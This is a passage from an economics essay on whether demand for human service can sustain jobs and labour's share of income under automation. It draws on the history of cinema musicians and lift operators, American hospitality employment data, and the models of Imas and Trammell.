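|---|---|
| 1926 | 22,000 |
| 1929 | over 19,000 |
| 1930 | under 14,000 |
| Most years after 1930 | around 5,000 |
| 1950 | 4,085 |

Musicians' employment in cinemas fell more steeply than the total suggests, because the 1950 figure includes 2,279 musicians in opera, ballet, plays and musicals. At most about 1,600 of the rest played in cinemas, compared with about 20,000 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted there in 1928. International Musician (1948), the magazine of the American Federation of Musicians, put the loss at 18,000 full-time jobs, while a history on the union's website gives about 22,000. The second estimate must be too high, since it equals the whole workforce of 1926 and several thousand musicians kept their jobs.

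Contracts delayed some dismissals. *Labor Troubles*, a chapter on the period, describes a St. Louis cinema that kept seven musicians on a full week's pay to play for two or three minutes between films. The owners could afford this because they saved far more by dismissing others.

Attendance was still rising when cinemas dismissed their musicians, so the Depression can't explain the dismissals, though it did make it harder for the musicians to find other work. In 1926, symphony orchestra managers struggled to lure good players away from theatres. By 1929, the orchestras had 20 applicants for every vacancy.

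Sound film also created jobs, though few went to these musicians. Cinemas often needed two licensed projectionists instead of one with a boy helper, and membership of the union for projectionists and stagehands rose from 24,342 in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931. But as the equipment became simpler, New York projectionists accepted a 25% pay cut.

### The Music Defense League

Some union branches wanted members to stop recording for films. Weber opposed this because he thought the studios would offer players annual salaries to leave the union. The studios needed only a few hundred musicians, so a tiny fraction of the membership could have broken a boycott. James Petrillo, who led the Chicago branch and later the whole union, objected that musicians, unlike most workers threatened by machines, were making the recordings that replaced them.

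Weber chose advertising instead. The union bought space in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines, according to Leiter, and early in 1930 it founded the Music Defense League to make audiences demand live music in theatres. Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* reproduces advertisements in which a robot grinds up instruments in a mincer or tries to soothe a baby. The union said it was defending art, and avoided presenting the dispute as workers against machines.

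People could join the League just by mailing a coupon, and more than three million did. Leiter puts the cost of the campaign at nearly $1 million over two years, while Smithsonian magazine puts it at over $500,000. Allegro's *Music History* (2010), published by the union's New York branch, reports that a 2% tax on members paid for the campaign.

When a New York newspaper asked six people about cinema orchestras, five wanted them back. Yet weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Allegro. As in the experiments with AI stories, people's stated preference did little to change what they bought. But the attendance figures don't prove that audiences preferred recorded music, because sound films also had speech, and few people could choose between a talking film with a live orchestra and the same film without one.

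Leiter thinks the League slowed job losses a little. It did not persuade cinema owners to rehire orchestras, and the New York branch turned to picketing in 1936. About 200 members occupied the RKO Palace theatre in 1937, but the branch gave up that July without lasting gains.

The union did better with radio for a while. Threatened with a strike, the networks and their affiliated stations agreed to spend $2 million a year more on staff musicians than the $3.5 million they were already spending. The Department of Justice advised that such agreements were illegal, and the parties let them lapse in 1940. The number of staff musicians then fell even as new stations opened.

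### More musicians than ever?

Ozimek accepts that the cinema musician's job is long gone, but argues that demand for live performance is strong enough to support more than 200,000 American musicians and composers today, even though recordings cost listeners almost nothing. A reader commenting on the essay objected that the number of musicians had grown about two and a half times since 1900 while the population had grown more than four and a half times, which would mean there are about half as many musicians per person.

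The Census Bureau series below, which counts musicians and music teachers together, gives a partial check. The last column shows those counts divided by the population.

| Year | Musicians and music teachers | Per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 92,000 | 12.1 |
| 1910 | 139,000 | 15.1 |
| 1920 | 130,000 | 12.3 |
| 1930 | 165,000 | 13.4 |
| 1940 | 167,000 | 12.6 |
| 1950 | 166,000 | 11.0 |
| 1960 | 198,000 | 11.0 |

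There are about 200,000 musicians and composers today, or about 6 per 10,000 people, half the 1900 figure. But Ozimek's category doesn't appear to include music teachers, who were probably a large part of the 1900 total. Chest of Books' *Population At Least 10 Years Of Age Engaged In Gainful Occupations* gives the census count for that year as 92,174, of whom 52,359 were women, and many of those women probably taught the piano. If half of the total were teachers, there were about 6 performers per 10,000 people in 1900, the same as now. If a quarter were teachers, there were about 9, and the rate has since fallen by a third.

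The reader's figure of half is probably too pessimistic, although the census counts can't settle the matter. The Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics, 1870-1930* warns that figures from before 1910 are only roughly comparable with later ones. Measured from 1910, the apparent fall is about 60%.

Even a constant number of musicians per person would be weak evidence that people want more human service as they grow richer. Average income after inflation is about seven times what it was in 1900. If musicians' pay had risen at the same rate, a constant number per person would mean that people spent roughly the same share of their income on musicians as before, and any fall would mean a smaller share.

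The table also shows how an occupation's total can hide heavy losses in one part of it. Theatres cut some 17,000 musicians after 1926, yet the census count barely changed between 1930 and 1950. The lost jobs were only about a tenth of the total, the census series includes people who were looking for work, and bars and nightclubs began hiring again when Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, ended in 1933. Union membership fell from 146,326 in 1929 to 101,111 in 1934 before it recovered.

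### Who earned a living

The theatre jobs that survived paid less. Musicians in American theatres earned about $7.07 million in 1950, or an average of $1,730 each. In the 1920s, when prices were lower, a cinema player on $60 a week would have earned $3,120 in a full year. Pay fell partly because most of the remaining work was occasional. Only 458 of the 9,635 cinemas with at least 500 seats hired any musicians in 1950, and only 57 did so all year round. Some players presumably also earned money elsewhere, but most could no longer make a full-time living from theatre work.

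Recording moved some of the money to a much smaller group of musicians. Leiter estimates that sound films created about 200 studio jobs paying $500 a week, more than eight times a cinema player's wage. Together they paid $100,000 a week, about a tenth of what theatres paid musicians in 1929. Successful composers also gained. Fox gave George and Ira Gershwin a $100,000 contract for one film, enough to pay 32 cinema players for a year.

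Star performers still earn large sums, as Ozimek's example of Taylor Swift shows. He also notes that bars pay terrible bands to play live. This is good evidence that customers enjoy live music, but many of the musicians would play for very little because they enjoy it too. This keeps live music cheap, whereas few waiters would work a Saturday night for so little. A bar can therefore have a band every weekend without giving anyone a full-time job.

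The historian James Kraft is more pessimistic than Ozimek, and calls the effect of technological change on working musicians as a group "devastating" in a passage quoted in *A New Sound of Music*, H-Soz-Kult's review of his book. The two accounts are compatible, because Kraft describes the people who lost their work and Ozimek counts those who do such work a century later.

### Lift operators

Lift operators show what can happen when customers have less reason to want a person. The Census Bureau series lists 13,000 operators in 1900, 97,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. New York had 35,000 in 1950 and 10,000 by 1963, according to a union president quoted in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963).

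Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* repeats an account in which the automatic lift dates from 1900 but Americans took five decades to become comfortable with it. If so, the number of operators grew sevenfold while a machine could already do their job. But the technology may not have been ready that early, since a chronology quoted by The Health Care Blog dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first lift without an operator to 1950. Earlier operators also had to control the speed and stop the car level with the floor, so passengers' discomfort was probably only part of the reason operators kept their jobs.

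Some passengers valued having an operator. In 1963, some young women in New York refused to board an empty automatic lift and waited until about half a dozen people were inside. Their unease didn't save the operators' jobs, because the building's owner paid the wages and few tenants were likely to move out over the loss of an operator.

The economist James Bessen found that lift operator was the only one of 270 occupations in the 1950 census to have disappeared because of automation, according to Fox News. But he counted an occupation as surviving even if most of one kind of work within it had gone. Cinema musicians don't count as a lost occupation because census officials grouped them with all other musicians.

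A few expensive buildings kept their lift operators, including the Carlyle, a luxury hotel in New York, where they wear white gloves. Staffing one lift around the clock at $35 an hour costs $840 a day, or $8 for each of 105 occupied rooms, which is 1% of an $800 bill. This takes just over four full-time operators, so 200 such buildings would employ roughly 840 people, less than 1% of the number working in 1950.

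## How retained jobs add up across the economy

The lift operators who kept their jobs work in a few expensive buildings, and there are far too few of them to affect total employment. Hotels and restaurants could end up the same way, with the expensive ones thriving but many fewer workers overall. Whether they do depends on how many people expensive hotels and restaurants employ now and how much more human service people would buy if they grew richer.

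### Jobs in American hospitality

American hotels, restaurants and bars had 14.3 million jobs in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Accommodation and Food Services* (2026). That is about 9% of all jobs outside farming. The annual counts below come from the bureau's *Employment for Accommodation and Food Services* (2026) and are slightly higher because they include the self-employed.

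| Millions of jobs | 1987 | 2019 | 2025 | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-service restaurants | 2.94 | 5.57 | 5.42 | 37.5% |
| Fast food, cafés and other limited service | 2.65 | 5.42 | 5.71 | 39.5% |
| Hotels and motels, except casino hotels | 1.26 | 1.70 | 1.57 | 10.9% |
| Bars, caterers, casino hotels and the rest | 1.08 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 12.1% |
| Total | 7.94 | 14.41 | 14.45 | 100% |

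Jobs have grown fastest where customers get the least service. Jobs at limited-service outlets more than doubled between 1987 and 2025, but hotel jobs rose by only a quarter. Since 2019, full-service restaurants have lost about 154,000 jobs and hotels about 126,000, while limited-service outlets have gained 284,000.

No official series counts jobs in premium outlets. The National Restaurant Association's *2026 State of the Restaurant Industry* (2026) groups fine dining with family and casual restaurants under full service. If fine dining accounts for 5 to 10% of full-service jobs, it employs between 270,000 and 540,000 people.

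Hotels allow a better estimate. PwC's *US Hospitality Directions* (2026) classes 3.1% of the 5.67 million American hotel rooms in 2025 as luxury and 12.5% as upper upscale, the next class down, which includes the main Hilton and Marriott brands. Hotel Management's *Operators improve labor efficiency amid rising wages, softer revenue* gives the hours of labour per occupied room as 4.48 at resorts, 2.57 at full-service hotels and 1.44 at select-service hotels, which offer fewer amenities. If luxury hotels need as many hours as resorts, upper upscale hotels as many as full-service hotels, and the rest as many as select-service hotels, luxury hotels account for about 9% of the work. That is within the 6 to 24% range that staffing ratios suggest. Adding upper upscale hotels brings the share to about 30%.

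Premium hotels and restaurants together therefore have between 400,000 and a million jobs, or 3 to 7% of the total. Counting every company-run Starbucks shop in the United States would add another 1.5 percentage points.

### A hundred jobs

Suppose that of 100 hospitality jobs, 20 are in premium outlets, 30 in mid-price outlets and 50 in budget outlets. Machines then become good and cheap, and premium outlets keep all their staff, mid-price outlets keep half and budget outlets keep a fifth.

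jobs left = 20 × 1 + 30 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.2 = 45

If outlets then kept the same number of staff for each meal or room sold, sales would have to multiply by about 2.2 (100 ÷ 45) to bring back all 100 jobs. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Jobs left | Rise in sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 2.2 times |
| Premium outlets keep 80% of staff | 41 | 2.4 times |
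| Mid-price outlets keep 70% | 51 | 2.0 times |
| Budget outlets keep 40% | 55 | 1.8 times |
| Premium outlets start with 5 jobs and budget ones with 65 | 33 | 3.0 times |

Of all the staffing decisions, those of budget outlets matter most because they have half of the jobs. A fast-food chain that keeps two workers in five does more for employment than a luxury hotel that keeps everyone. But the size of the premium segment matters even more, and 20 jobs in 100 is a generous estimate, since the real share is probably under 10. With 5 premium jobs in 100, sales would have to triple.

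Sales here means the number of meals and rooms sold, so higher prices don't count. If only premium outlets grew, their sales would have to increase 3.75-fold to make up for the 55 lost jobs. If only budget outlets grew, their sales would have to increase 6.5-fold, because each extra meal there needs so little labour.

Automation would raise demand somewhat by lowering prices. Labour costs are about 32% of a fast-food outlet's sales, so cutting them by four-fifths saves about 25 cents of each dollar. If the machines cost 5 cents and the outlet passes on the rest, prices fall by 20%. Customers who spend the same amount would then buy 25% more meals. That would turn the 10 remaining budget jobs into 12.5, so most of the growth would have to come from elsewhere.

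### How long demand takes to double

Hospitality jobs grew to 1.8 times their starting number in the 38 years to 2025. Restaurant sales per worker were flat for most of that time and then jumped by about 15%, so sales after inflation roughly doubled. At that pace, sales would take about 40 years to reach 2.2 times their starting level. The American population grew by about 40% over the period, which explains a good part of the increase.

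Restaurant sales are growing more slowly now. C-Store Dive, a trade publication for convenience shops, reports that the National Restaurant Association expected sales to rise only about 1% in 2026 after inflation, and that customers, especially those on low incomes, had cut back the year before. At 1% a year, sales would take about 80 years to grow 2.2-fold. If automation took 20 years, sales would have to grow about 4% a year to keep the number of jobs steady.

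AI might make people richer much faster than in the past, so the pace of the past 40 years may be a poor guide. In that case, the required rise in income depends on income elasticity, or how fast spending on hospitality grows relative to income. With an elasticity of 1, incomes would have to rise 2.2-fold. With 1.5, they would have to rise 1.7-fold, which takes about 27 years at 2% a year. With 0.5, they would have to rise nearly fivefold.

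### Income effects and price effects

Imas expects strong growth largely because of a 2021 *Econometrica* paper by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri on why spending and workers moved from farming to manufacturing and then to services.

A cheaper product can change spending in two ways. If a household spends 400 dollars a month on food and the price halves, it can eat as before and have 200 dollars left over. If it spends most of that on things it couldn't previously afford, such as a holiday, economists call this an income effect. A price effect is the change that comes only from food becoming cheaper relative to everything else. Imas reports an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that income effects account for over 75% of the structural change they observed, and price effects for about a quarter.

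This is good evidence that people buy different things as they grow richer, not just more of the same, but weaker evidence that they will buy human service. Insurance, telephone calls and software were among the services that grew over the twentieth century, and customers rarely care whether a person provides those. Many services also employed a lot of people because nobody knew how to automate them. Imas expects people to keep providing relational services for a different reason, which is that automating them would remove part of what the buyer is paying for. The historical estimates can't be used to test that, because until recently the two kinds of service looked the same in the data.

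Imas also relies on Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of services whose productivity doesn't grow to become more expensive relative to everything else. He argues that this helps workers because a growing share of spending goes to the sector that still needs them. But if the price of a haircut doubles and people get their hair cut as often as before, spending on haircuts doubles without creating work for more barbers, though existing barbers may earn more. The 55 lost jobs return only if customers buy more service, which rising prices discourage.

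### What richer households buy

The main evidence on income comes from comparing rich and poor households in the same year. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey for 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth. According to Imas, the ratio was much larger for categories with a strong relational component, such as eating out, entertainment and education.

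If elasticity is the same at every income, a category has an elasticity of 1.5 only if the richest fifth of households spend 8.9 times as much on it as the poorest fifth. A ratio of 6 implies an elasticity of about 1.2. Richer households also tend to have more people and more earners, so some of their restaurant meals replace cooking that nobody had time for, a need that a machine could meet as well as a waiter could.

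From 2016 to 2025, spending on luxury hotel rooms rose by about 25% after inflation, based on PwC's figures for rooms sold and average rates, while spending on all hotel rooms rose by only about 5%. The American economy also grew by about 25%, which suggests that luxury hotel spending has an income elasticity of about 1, though the pandemic and competition from home rentals make this estimate rough. The change is smaller still in rooms filled, with luxury hotels filling 16,000 more a night than in 2016 and the cheapest hotel class filling 56,000 fewer.

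Hotel builders don't seem to expect a sudden shift toward luxury. According to CoStar's *U.S. hotel construction down for 15 consecutive months* (2026), luxury is set to grow fastest, with new rooms equal to 4.5% of existing luxury rooms under construction in March 2026. But those 8,039 rooms are only 6% of all hotel rooms being built. More than half of the rooms being built are in the upscale and upper midscale classes, where hotels usually have far fewer staff than luxury hotels.

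Spending on necessities also leaves households less to spend on services than economic growth alone suggests. Hong (2026), in *Americans now spend nearly half of their budgets on food and housing*, reports that in 2025 these two items took their largest share in 15 years. Official figures for food include restaurant meals, so some of this money can still go to waiters. Housing is a harder problem because AI may make many goods cheap but can't make more land near the centre of a city, and rents there could absorb much of what households save elsewhere.

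In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, as Imas summarises it, the economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services, those in which wages make up much of the cost. Economic growth therefore raises demand for labour, but technology has had the opposite effect, and labour's share of income has fallen.

Workers' share of spending can fall even as households spend more of their money on things with high labor costs. Suppose households spend half their money on things in which wages are 70 cents of each dollar, and half on things in which wages are 50 cents. Workers receive 60% of spending. Households then grow richer and put 60% of their money into the first group, which would raise the workers' share to 62%. Meanwhile, machines reduce wages by 5 cents per dollar of spending in both groups, so the share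 ends up at 57%.

Hubmer's result supports Imas on the direction of spending. However, a service can be labour-intensive because customers want a person or because no machine can yet do the work, and Hubmer's measure doesn't distinguish the two. Rich households spend a lot on cleaning and gardening, for example, but many would presumably be happy with a robot that cleaned properly.

### Nearly 50 million relational jobs

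Imas argues that the relational sector is already large and employs nearly 50 million Americans. He doesn't itemise the figure in his essay. He lists nurses, doctors, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, personal chefs and hospitality workers in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*.

Adding up whole industries gives about the same number as Imas's count. Nevada Workforce's *US Economic Summary* (2026) puts private education and health services at 28.0 million jobs in July 2026, leisure and hospitality at 16.9 million, and other services, which include hairdressers, churches and car repairers, at 6.0 million. The total is 50.9 million, or 32% of all jobs outside farming. If Imas also counted whole industries, the count includes hospital billing clerks, dishwashers and laundry workers, and it may leave out teachers at state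 schools, whom the official figures count under government.

Counting by occupation gives a narrower estimate of relational work in hospitality. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.09 million waiters and 248,000 hotel desk clerks in the sector in 2025, about 16% of its jobs. Another 3.37 million people prepare and serve food in fast-food outlets and similar places, and many of them do both in one shift. Even if all these food workers count as relational, the three groups make up about 39% of the sector. Nearly two million people work as cooks in its restaurants and fast-food kitchens. Including bartenders and hosts would raise the relational share, but many of the sector's workers never speak to a guest.

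Imas told Lichtenberg that doctors and teachers now do work that is half relational and half open to automation, and he expects the relational half to become the core of the job. Whether this preserves the number of jobs depends on how much personal attention people want. If half of the work in 50 million jobs is relational and machines take the other half, the remaining work is enough for 25 million people. All 50 million can stay only if patients, pupils and guests receive twice as much attention as they do now.

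A school whose software did all the marking could give each pupil more of a teacher's time, and many parents would want it to. But governments and insurers pay for much of health care and education, so whether to provide more attention or cut staff is often a budget decision. Parents at a state school usually can't pay extra for more of a teacher's time, the way a hotel guest can pay 20 dollars more for a hotel with a concierge.

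Recent figures support Imas's view of where jobs are going. Private education and health services added 550,000 jobs in the year to July 2026, while the economy as a whole added only 316,000, so all other sectors together lost about 234,000. Population ageing probably explains much of the growth in education and health, since older people need more care whether or not machines are cheap. Leisure and hospitality, where customers have the most freedom to choose a machine, added 83,000.

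### What the remaining jobs would pay

If displaced workers all look for the same human-only jobs, they bid down one another's pay, which economists call crowding. Alex Susskind, who studied restaurant tablets, described restaurants as a traditional refuge in Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows that restaurants are staffing up* (2025), saying that when other work becomes scarce, "the restaurant business is always there." Restaurants and bars added more than 36,000 jobs in September 2025, more than almost any other sector.

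Restaurants and bars don't always take in workers who can't find other jobs. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Restaurants and bars lost 21,600 jobs that month, more than the net loss across the whole economy. These are preliminary figures for one month.

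Labour makes up about a third of a restaurant's costs, so a 10% pay cut lets it lower prices by about 3%. If customers go on spending the same amount, they buy about 3% more meals, and the restaurant needs about 3% more staff. By this rough estimate, restaurants would have to lower prices by about 17% to absorb 20% more workers, which means cutting pay by about half. Minimum wages would prevent much of that cut, and some of these workers would stay unemployed.

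The estimate leaves out the effect of lower wages, which make staff more likely to pass the keep-or-replace rule. In the café example, a worker paid 20 dollars an hour has to bring in 15 dollars of extra margin, but one paid 12 dollars has to bring in only 7. Crowding lowers wages, so it can save jobs that customers don't value enough to support at current pay. Someone who counted only the jobs might credit the human premium for their survival, when workers had kept them by accepting lower pay.

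The same process ran in reverse during the pandemic. Workers were scarce, and low wages grew much faster between 2019 and 2022 than in any other American business cycle, according to Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, quoted in Restaurant Dive. Restaurant pay growth has since levelled off, while unemployment among restaurant workers remains high.

Hospitality pay is already low. Nine in ten waiters earn less than $31.12 an hour including tips, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics put average private-sector pay at $36.86 an hour in November 2025. Someone on average pay who lost their job to software and became a waiter would probably take a pay cut of about 16% or more.

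Pay also depends on which part of the job the machine takes over. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, whose work Imas discusses, found that accounting software took over the simpler tasks of bookkeeping clerks, leaving a more specialised job that paid more and fewer people could do. Inventory systems took over the harder tasks in warehouses, and the job became open to more people and paid less. In restaurants, automation could raise or lower pay. A robot that carries plates leaves the waiter with conversation and advice, which not everyone does well. A tablet that lists every wine and allergen makes an average waiter nearly as useful as a good one. The tablets at the restaurant chain that Tan and Netessine studied helped weaker waiters most, which suggests lower pay.

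### Workers who stay but are replaceable

Workers may lose something even if they keep both the job and the wage. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who value both producing something useful and making a difference by doing it themselves. In the model, a machine that can do the task reduces the difference they make, even if nobody uses it, though what they produce is just as useful.

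When wages can adjust, a firm has to pay more to fill a job that has become less meaningful, which can lead it to buy the machine instead. Suppose a worker costs 20 dollars an hour, the machine costs 16, and the worker brings in 5 dollars an hour more margin than the machine would. The firm keeps the worker, because the extra margin is more than the 4 dollars it would save. Now suppose that knowing about the machine makes the job worth 2 dollars an hour less to the worker, who asks for 22. The saving rises to 6 dollars and the firm buys the machine, even though neither the machine's nor the worker's performance has changed.

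If an existing contract fixes the wage, the worker bears the loss instead, up to the amount by which the wage exceeds the least they would accept, which economists call the worker's rent. A worker who earns 20 dollars but would have stayed for 18.50 has a rent of 1.50. After a loss of 2 dollars, they need 20.50 to stay, so they absorb 1.50 and the firm has to cover the other 50 cents.

Gans also finds that the inventor can profit from this loss, even when the invention leaves people worse off overall. A company selling the machine sets its fee by comparison with the human alternative, which the machine has made more expensive. Workers or employers at firms that never buy the machine still bear the cost, and the inventor has no reason to take it into account.

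This result is theoretical and doesn't measure how much workers care. It should matter least in hospitality jobs where customers want a person, because a machine can't do the same job there. A pianist in a hotel bar knows that a speaker could play the tune, but also that the guests came to watch someone play. A petrol attendant in New Jersey, whose job exists because the law requires it, has less of that comfort. Crowding also weakens the prediction that firms must pay more, since workers with no other job to go to can't easily hold out for compensation.

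### Who has to have the money

The rich alone couldn't employ enough people, which partly answers the objection that the relational economy could mean most people serving a rich few for low pay. The United States has about 134 million households. If the richest 1% each paid for five full-time workers, they would support 6.7 million jobs, about 4% of the national total. In the hundred-job example, hospitality alone would lose 7.9 million jobs.

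Inequality needn't reduce the demand for human service much, and it is less likely to if that demand has a high income elasticity. If one household receives a million dollars of new income, saves half and spends 30% of the rest on personal service, service workers get 150,000 dollars. If 20 households share the million, save a tenth and spend 15% of the rest on service, workers get 135,000 dollars. But inequality does affect who is served. The evidence Imas uses to argue that the jobs will exist also supports the critics' fear that they will mostly be jobs serving the rich.

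Fine-dining restaurants get 41% of their sales from travellers and visitors on average, and fast-food restaurants about a quarter, according to the National Restaurant Association's *Softer tourism spending is making business conditions more challenging for restaurants*. If office workers lost their jobs to AI, weekends away and dinners out would be among the first things they gave up. The waiters who served them would then lose income, even if no restaurant had bought a machine.

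Imas has written about a worse version of this, in which demand collapses because displaced workers have no money and the owners of the machines already have all they want. He thinks it unlikely because people never fully satisfy their wish for things that others can't have. That wish keeps owners spending, but exclusive products support few jobs by design. He also told Lichtenberg that the result depends on how fast the change happens, since workers and institutions need time to adjust. Human service can employ large numbers of people only if much of the population has an income from wages, from shares in the companies that own the machines, or from the government.

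Personal service is less able to replace lost factory jobs in poorer countries. Imas says his framework works best in the developed world, because many developing economies have grown by making commodities for rich countries. If a factory in a rich country can produce shirts with hardly any workers, a garment worker in Bangladesh may lose her job. Most of the local customers who might pay for personal service are poor, and restaurants can't export that service.

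Foreign tourists and low wages could both soften the loss. Tourists spend money earned in rich countries, which helps pay local waiters, although only some places attract enough tourists. Low wages protect local service jobs for longer, since a café that pays its staff 1.50 dollars an hour has no reason to buy a machine that costs 5 dollars an hour. The café would keep all its workers, but it would still pay them 1.50 dollars an hour.

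## Whether demand for human service can sustain labour's share of income

Labour's share of national income can shrink even if every waiter keeps their job. Most economic models predict that this share will fall towards zero once machines can do everything, because machines can multiply much faster than people. Imas and Trammell both think those models give too little weight to people's preference for human service, but they disagree about whether that preference can keep the share from falling to zero.

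### Imas's argument, step by step

Imas starts with commodities, goods whose value to the buyer doesn't depend on who made them. He supposes that machines become able to make all of them, which he calls a big if, and that their prices fall as a result. Prices fall only if companies compete, since a company with a patent could automate its factory and keep its price the same.

When machines make goods cheaper, households have money left to spend on something new. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri found that this income effect explains most past structural change. But it works only if a household still has its income, and the same machines may have taken the job that provided it.

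Imas then has to explain why people would spend the spare money on work done by other people. He argues that people can have enough food or clothing but never enough status, because status depends on comparison with others. He cites the French thinker René Girard, who held that people desire things because others desire them. The economist Thorstein Veblen made a similar point in 1899. If people spend money to rank above their neighbours, making everyone richer won't satisfy them, since the ranking stays the same. Imas's experiments on exclusion suggest that this motive affects even small purchases such as T-shirts.

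The appeal to status seems to me the weakest step in the argument. An hour of a person's attention is scarce and can show that the buyer is rich, but the same is true of a seafront house or an old painting. Even if people never stop wanting status, they may not seek it through human service. Imas accepts that land, energy and computing power may also absorb much income.

If the money does go to people, spending moves to the relational sector. Imas says the labour share may well shrink, and claims only that it will remain substantial. Restaurants show how both could happen. The median American full-service restaurant spends 36.5% of its sales on staff. If machines did all other work and people spent half their income in places like that, workers would receive about 18% of all income, compared with 53% of American output today. Even if people spent everything there, the figure would be 36.5%.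 Wages would take a larger part of the bill as food and equipment got cheaper, though the rent on a good site might not fall. Schools and care homes already spend more of their budgets on staff than restaurants do.

### Why a mild taste for human service can be enough

Trammell's essay for Forethought contains a simple model in which the labour share rises almost to 100%. A person's enjoyment, u, comes from machine-made goods, K, and human service, L:

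u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

The number e is about 2.718, so e^−K shrinks towards zero as K grows. People can get at most 10 units of enjoyment from machine goods, however many they have. Human service can add at most 1 more, and nobody needs it to live well.

Suppose there is always one unit of labour per person. People divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each thing brings the same enjoyment. Prices are therefore proportional to the value of the last unit of each. The last unit of machine goods is worth 10e^−K and the last unit of human service is worth e^−1, or about 0.37. The price of human service, measured in machine goods, is the second value divided by the first.

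| Machine goods per person (K) | Price of one unit of human service, in machine goods | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

At K = 5, for example, the average person earns 5.5 units by working and machine owners earn 5, so workers receive 5.5 of the 10.5 units, or 52%.

At K = 10, human service provides only about 6% of people's total enjoyment but takes 99% of their spending. This is because price depends on how much people want a little more of something, which is also why plentiful water is cheaper than diamonds. By K = 10, another unit of machine goods is worth almost nothing, while human service is as scarce as ever. If people liked human service only a tenth as much, the labour share at K = 10 would still be 89%.

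The labour share also falls from 29% to 9% between the first two rows before it rises, so the recent fall in the American share is compatible with a later recovery. The model can't predict employment, because it assumes everyone works whether the labour share is 9% or 99%.

The same equation implies that human service is a luxury. Trammell calculates that, with five units of machine goods per person, someone with a budget below about 38% of the average would buy no human service. A very rich person would spend about five-sixths of their budget on it. This fits Hubmer's finding that richer households buy more labour-intensive things.

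Trammell argues that standard models miss the possibility that demand for human service could sustain labour's share, because they treat all production as a single output that people can either consume or turn into new machines. In such models, the labour share stays high only if people remain necessary for making machines as well as consumer goods. In his model, robots can build robots, and human labour is scarce only in producing what consumers buy.

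This result depends on the ceiling of 10 on enjoyment of machine goods, so how fast people tire of those goods matters more here than how much they like being served. If enjoyment instead rose with the logarithm of K, it would never level off, and each doubling of K would halve the value of the last unit. Spending on machine goods would then never shrink relative to spending on people. With a weight of 10 on the logarithm, workers would receive about 3.5% of income however rich the country became.

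Computing shows that growing supply can shrink a good's share of the economy, but also that new uses can raise its price. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen even though the number of transistors has grown enormously. But Patel adds that Nvidia's H100 AI chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although better chips now exist, because smarter AI models have made computing more useful.

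### Other things that stay scarce

Trammell doesn't expect his own model to come true, partly because labour wouldn't be the only thing in fixed supply. His examples include natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets and patented goods. If the model had one such good that people liked as much as human service, workers could never get more than half of all income. With nine such goods, the limit would be a tenth. Both sides of this comparison are small today, with mining at 1.2% of American GDP and wages in arts, entertainment and recreation under 0.6%.

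People also buy some things to beat an opponent, such as weapons, advertising and legal services. If both sides in a lawsuit double their use of legal software, neither gains an advantage, and each would still pay for one. Spending on these "contest goods", as Trammell calls them, may therefore hold up however cheap the software gets. Trammell accepts that the effect can go either way. Spending on legal work would shrink if extra work stopped changing verdicts beyond some point, but military spending could keep growing if the larger army always won. If contest goods kept a steady share of spending, they would stop the labour share from reaching 100% without pushing it to zero.

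Some people may also never have enough of what machines can provide. Trammell's examples include longer lives and philanthropy. A utilitarian who thought that machines could create happy artificial minds would always have a use for more machines.

### The time that human service takes

An hour with a person is an hour not spent on something else. Trammell changes the model to allow for this, with L now the fraction of a consumer's time spent with a person and N the quality of what machines offer:

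u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

An hour with a person is worth 1, and an hour with machines is worth N(1 − e^−K). If N is 2, an hour with machines is worth 0.79 at K = 0.5, so the consumer spends all their time with people. At K = 1 it is worth 1.26, and the consumer wouldn't want a person's company even for free. Trammell compares this to riders who prefer Waymo and, once rich, wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free. Appetite is limited, as time is, so every meal cooked by a person takes the place of one that a machine might have cooked better.

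The all-or-nothing switch is an artefact of the equation, since real people like variety. The objection is also stronger for services that take more of the customer's time. A guided walk takes an afternoon, whereas a barista takes thirty seconds and a waiter takes hardly any time from diners who are already at the table. But restaurants still have to compete with an evening at home. Americans have already replaced a good deal of table service with takeaway, which suggests that this competition exists even without astonishing new entertainment.

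### New products and the Coca-Cola example

Trammell's most important objection is that new products can raise the limit on how much people want to spend on goods. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. After a thousand years of growth, the share spent on singers is still close to zero. People instead bought goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

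He makes the same point with soft drinks. If the only sodas were Coke and 7Up, and the supply of 7Up grew without limit while the supply of Coke stayed fixed, Coke would end up with most of the spending. Coca-Cola even had an advantage workers would lack, because it could choose how much to sell. Yet the original drink's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today. Besides making more 7Up, competitors invented new drinks, because a popular and expensive product gives others a reason to develop substitutes.

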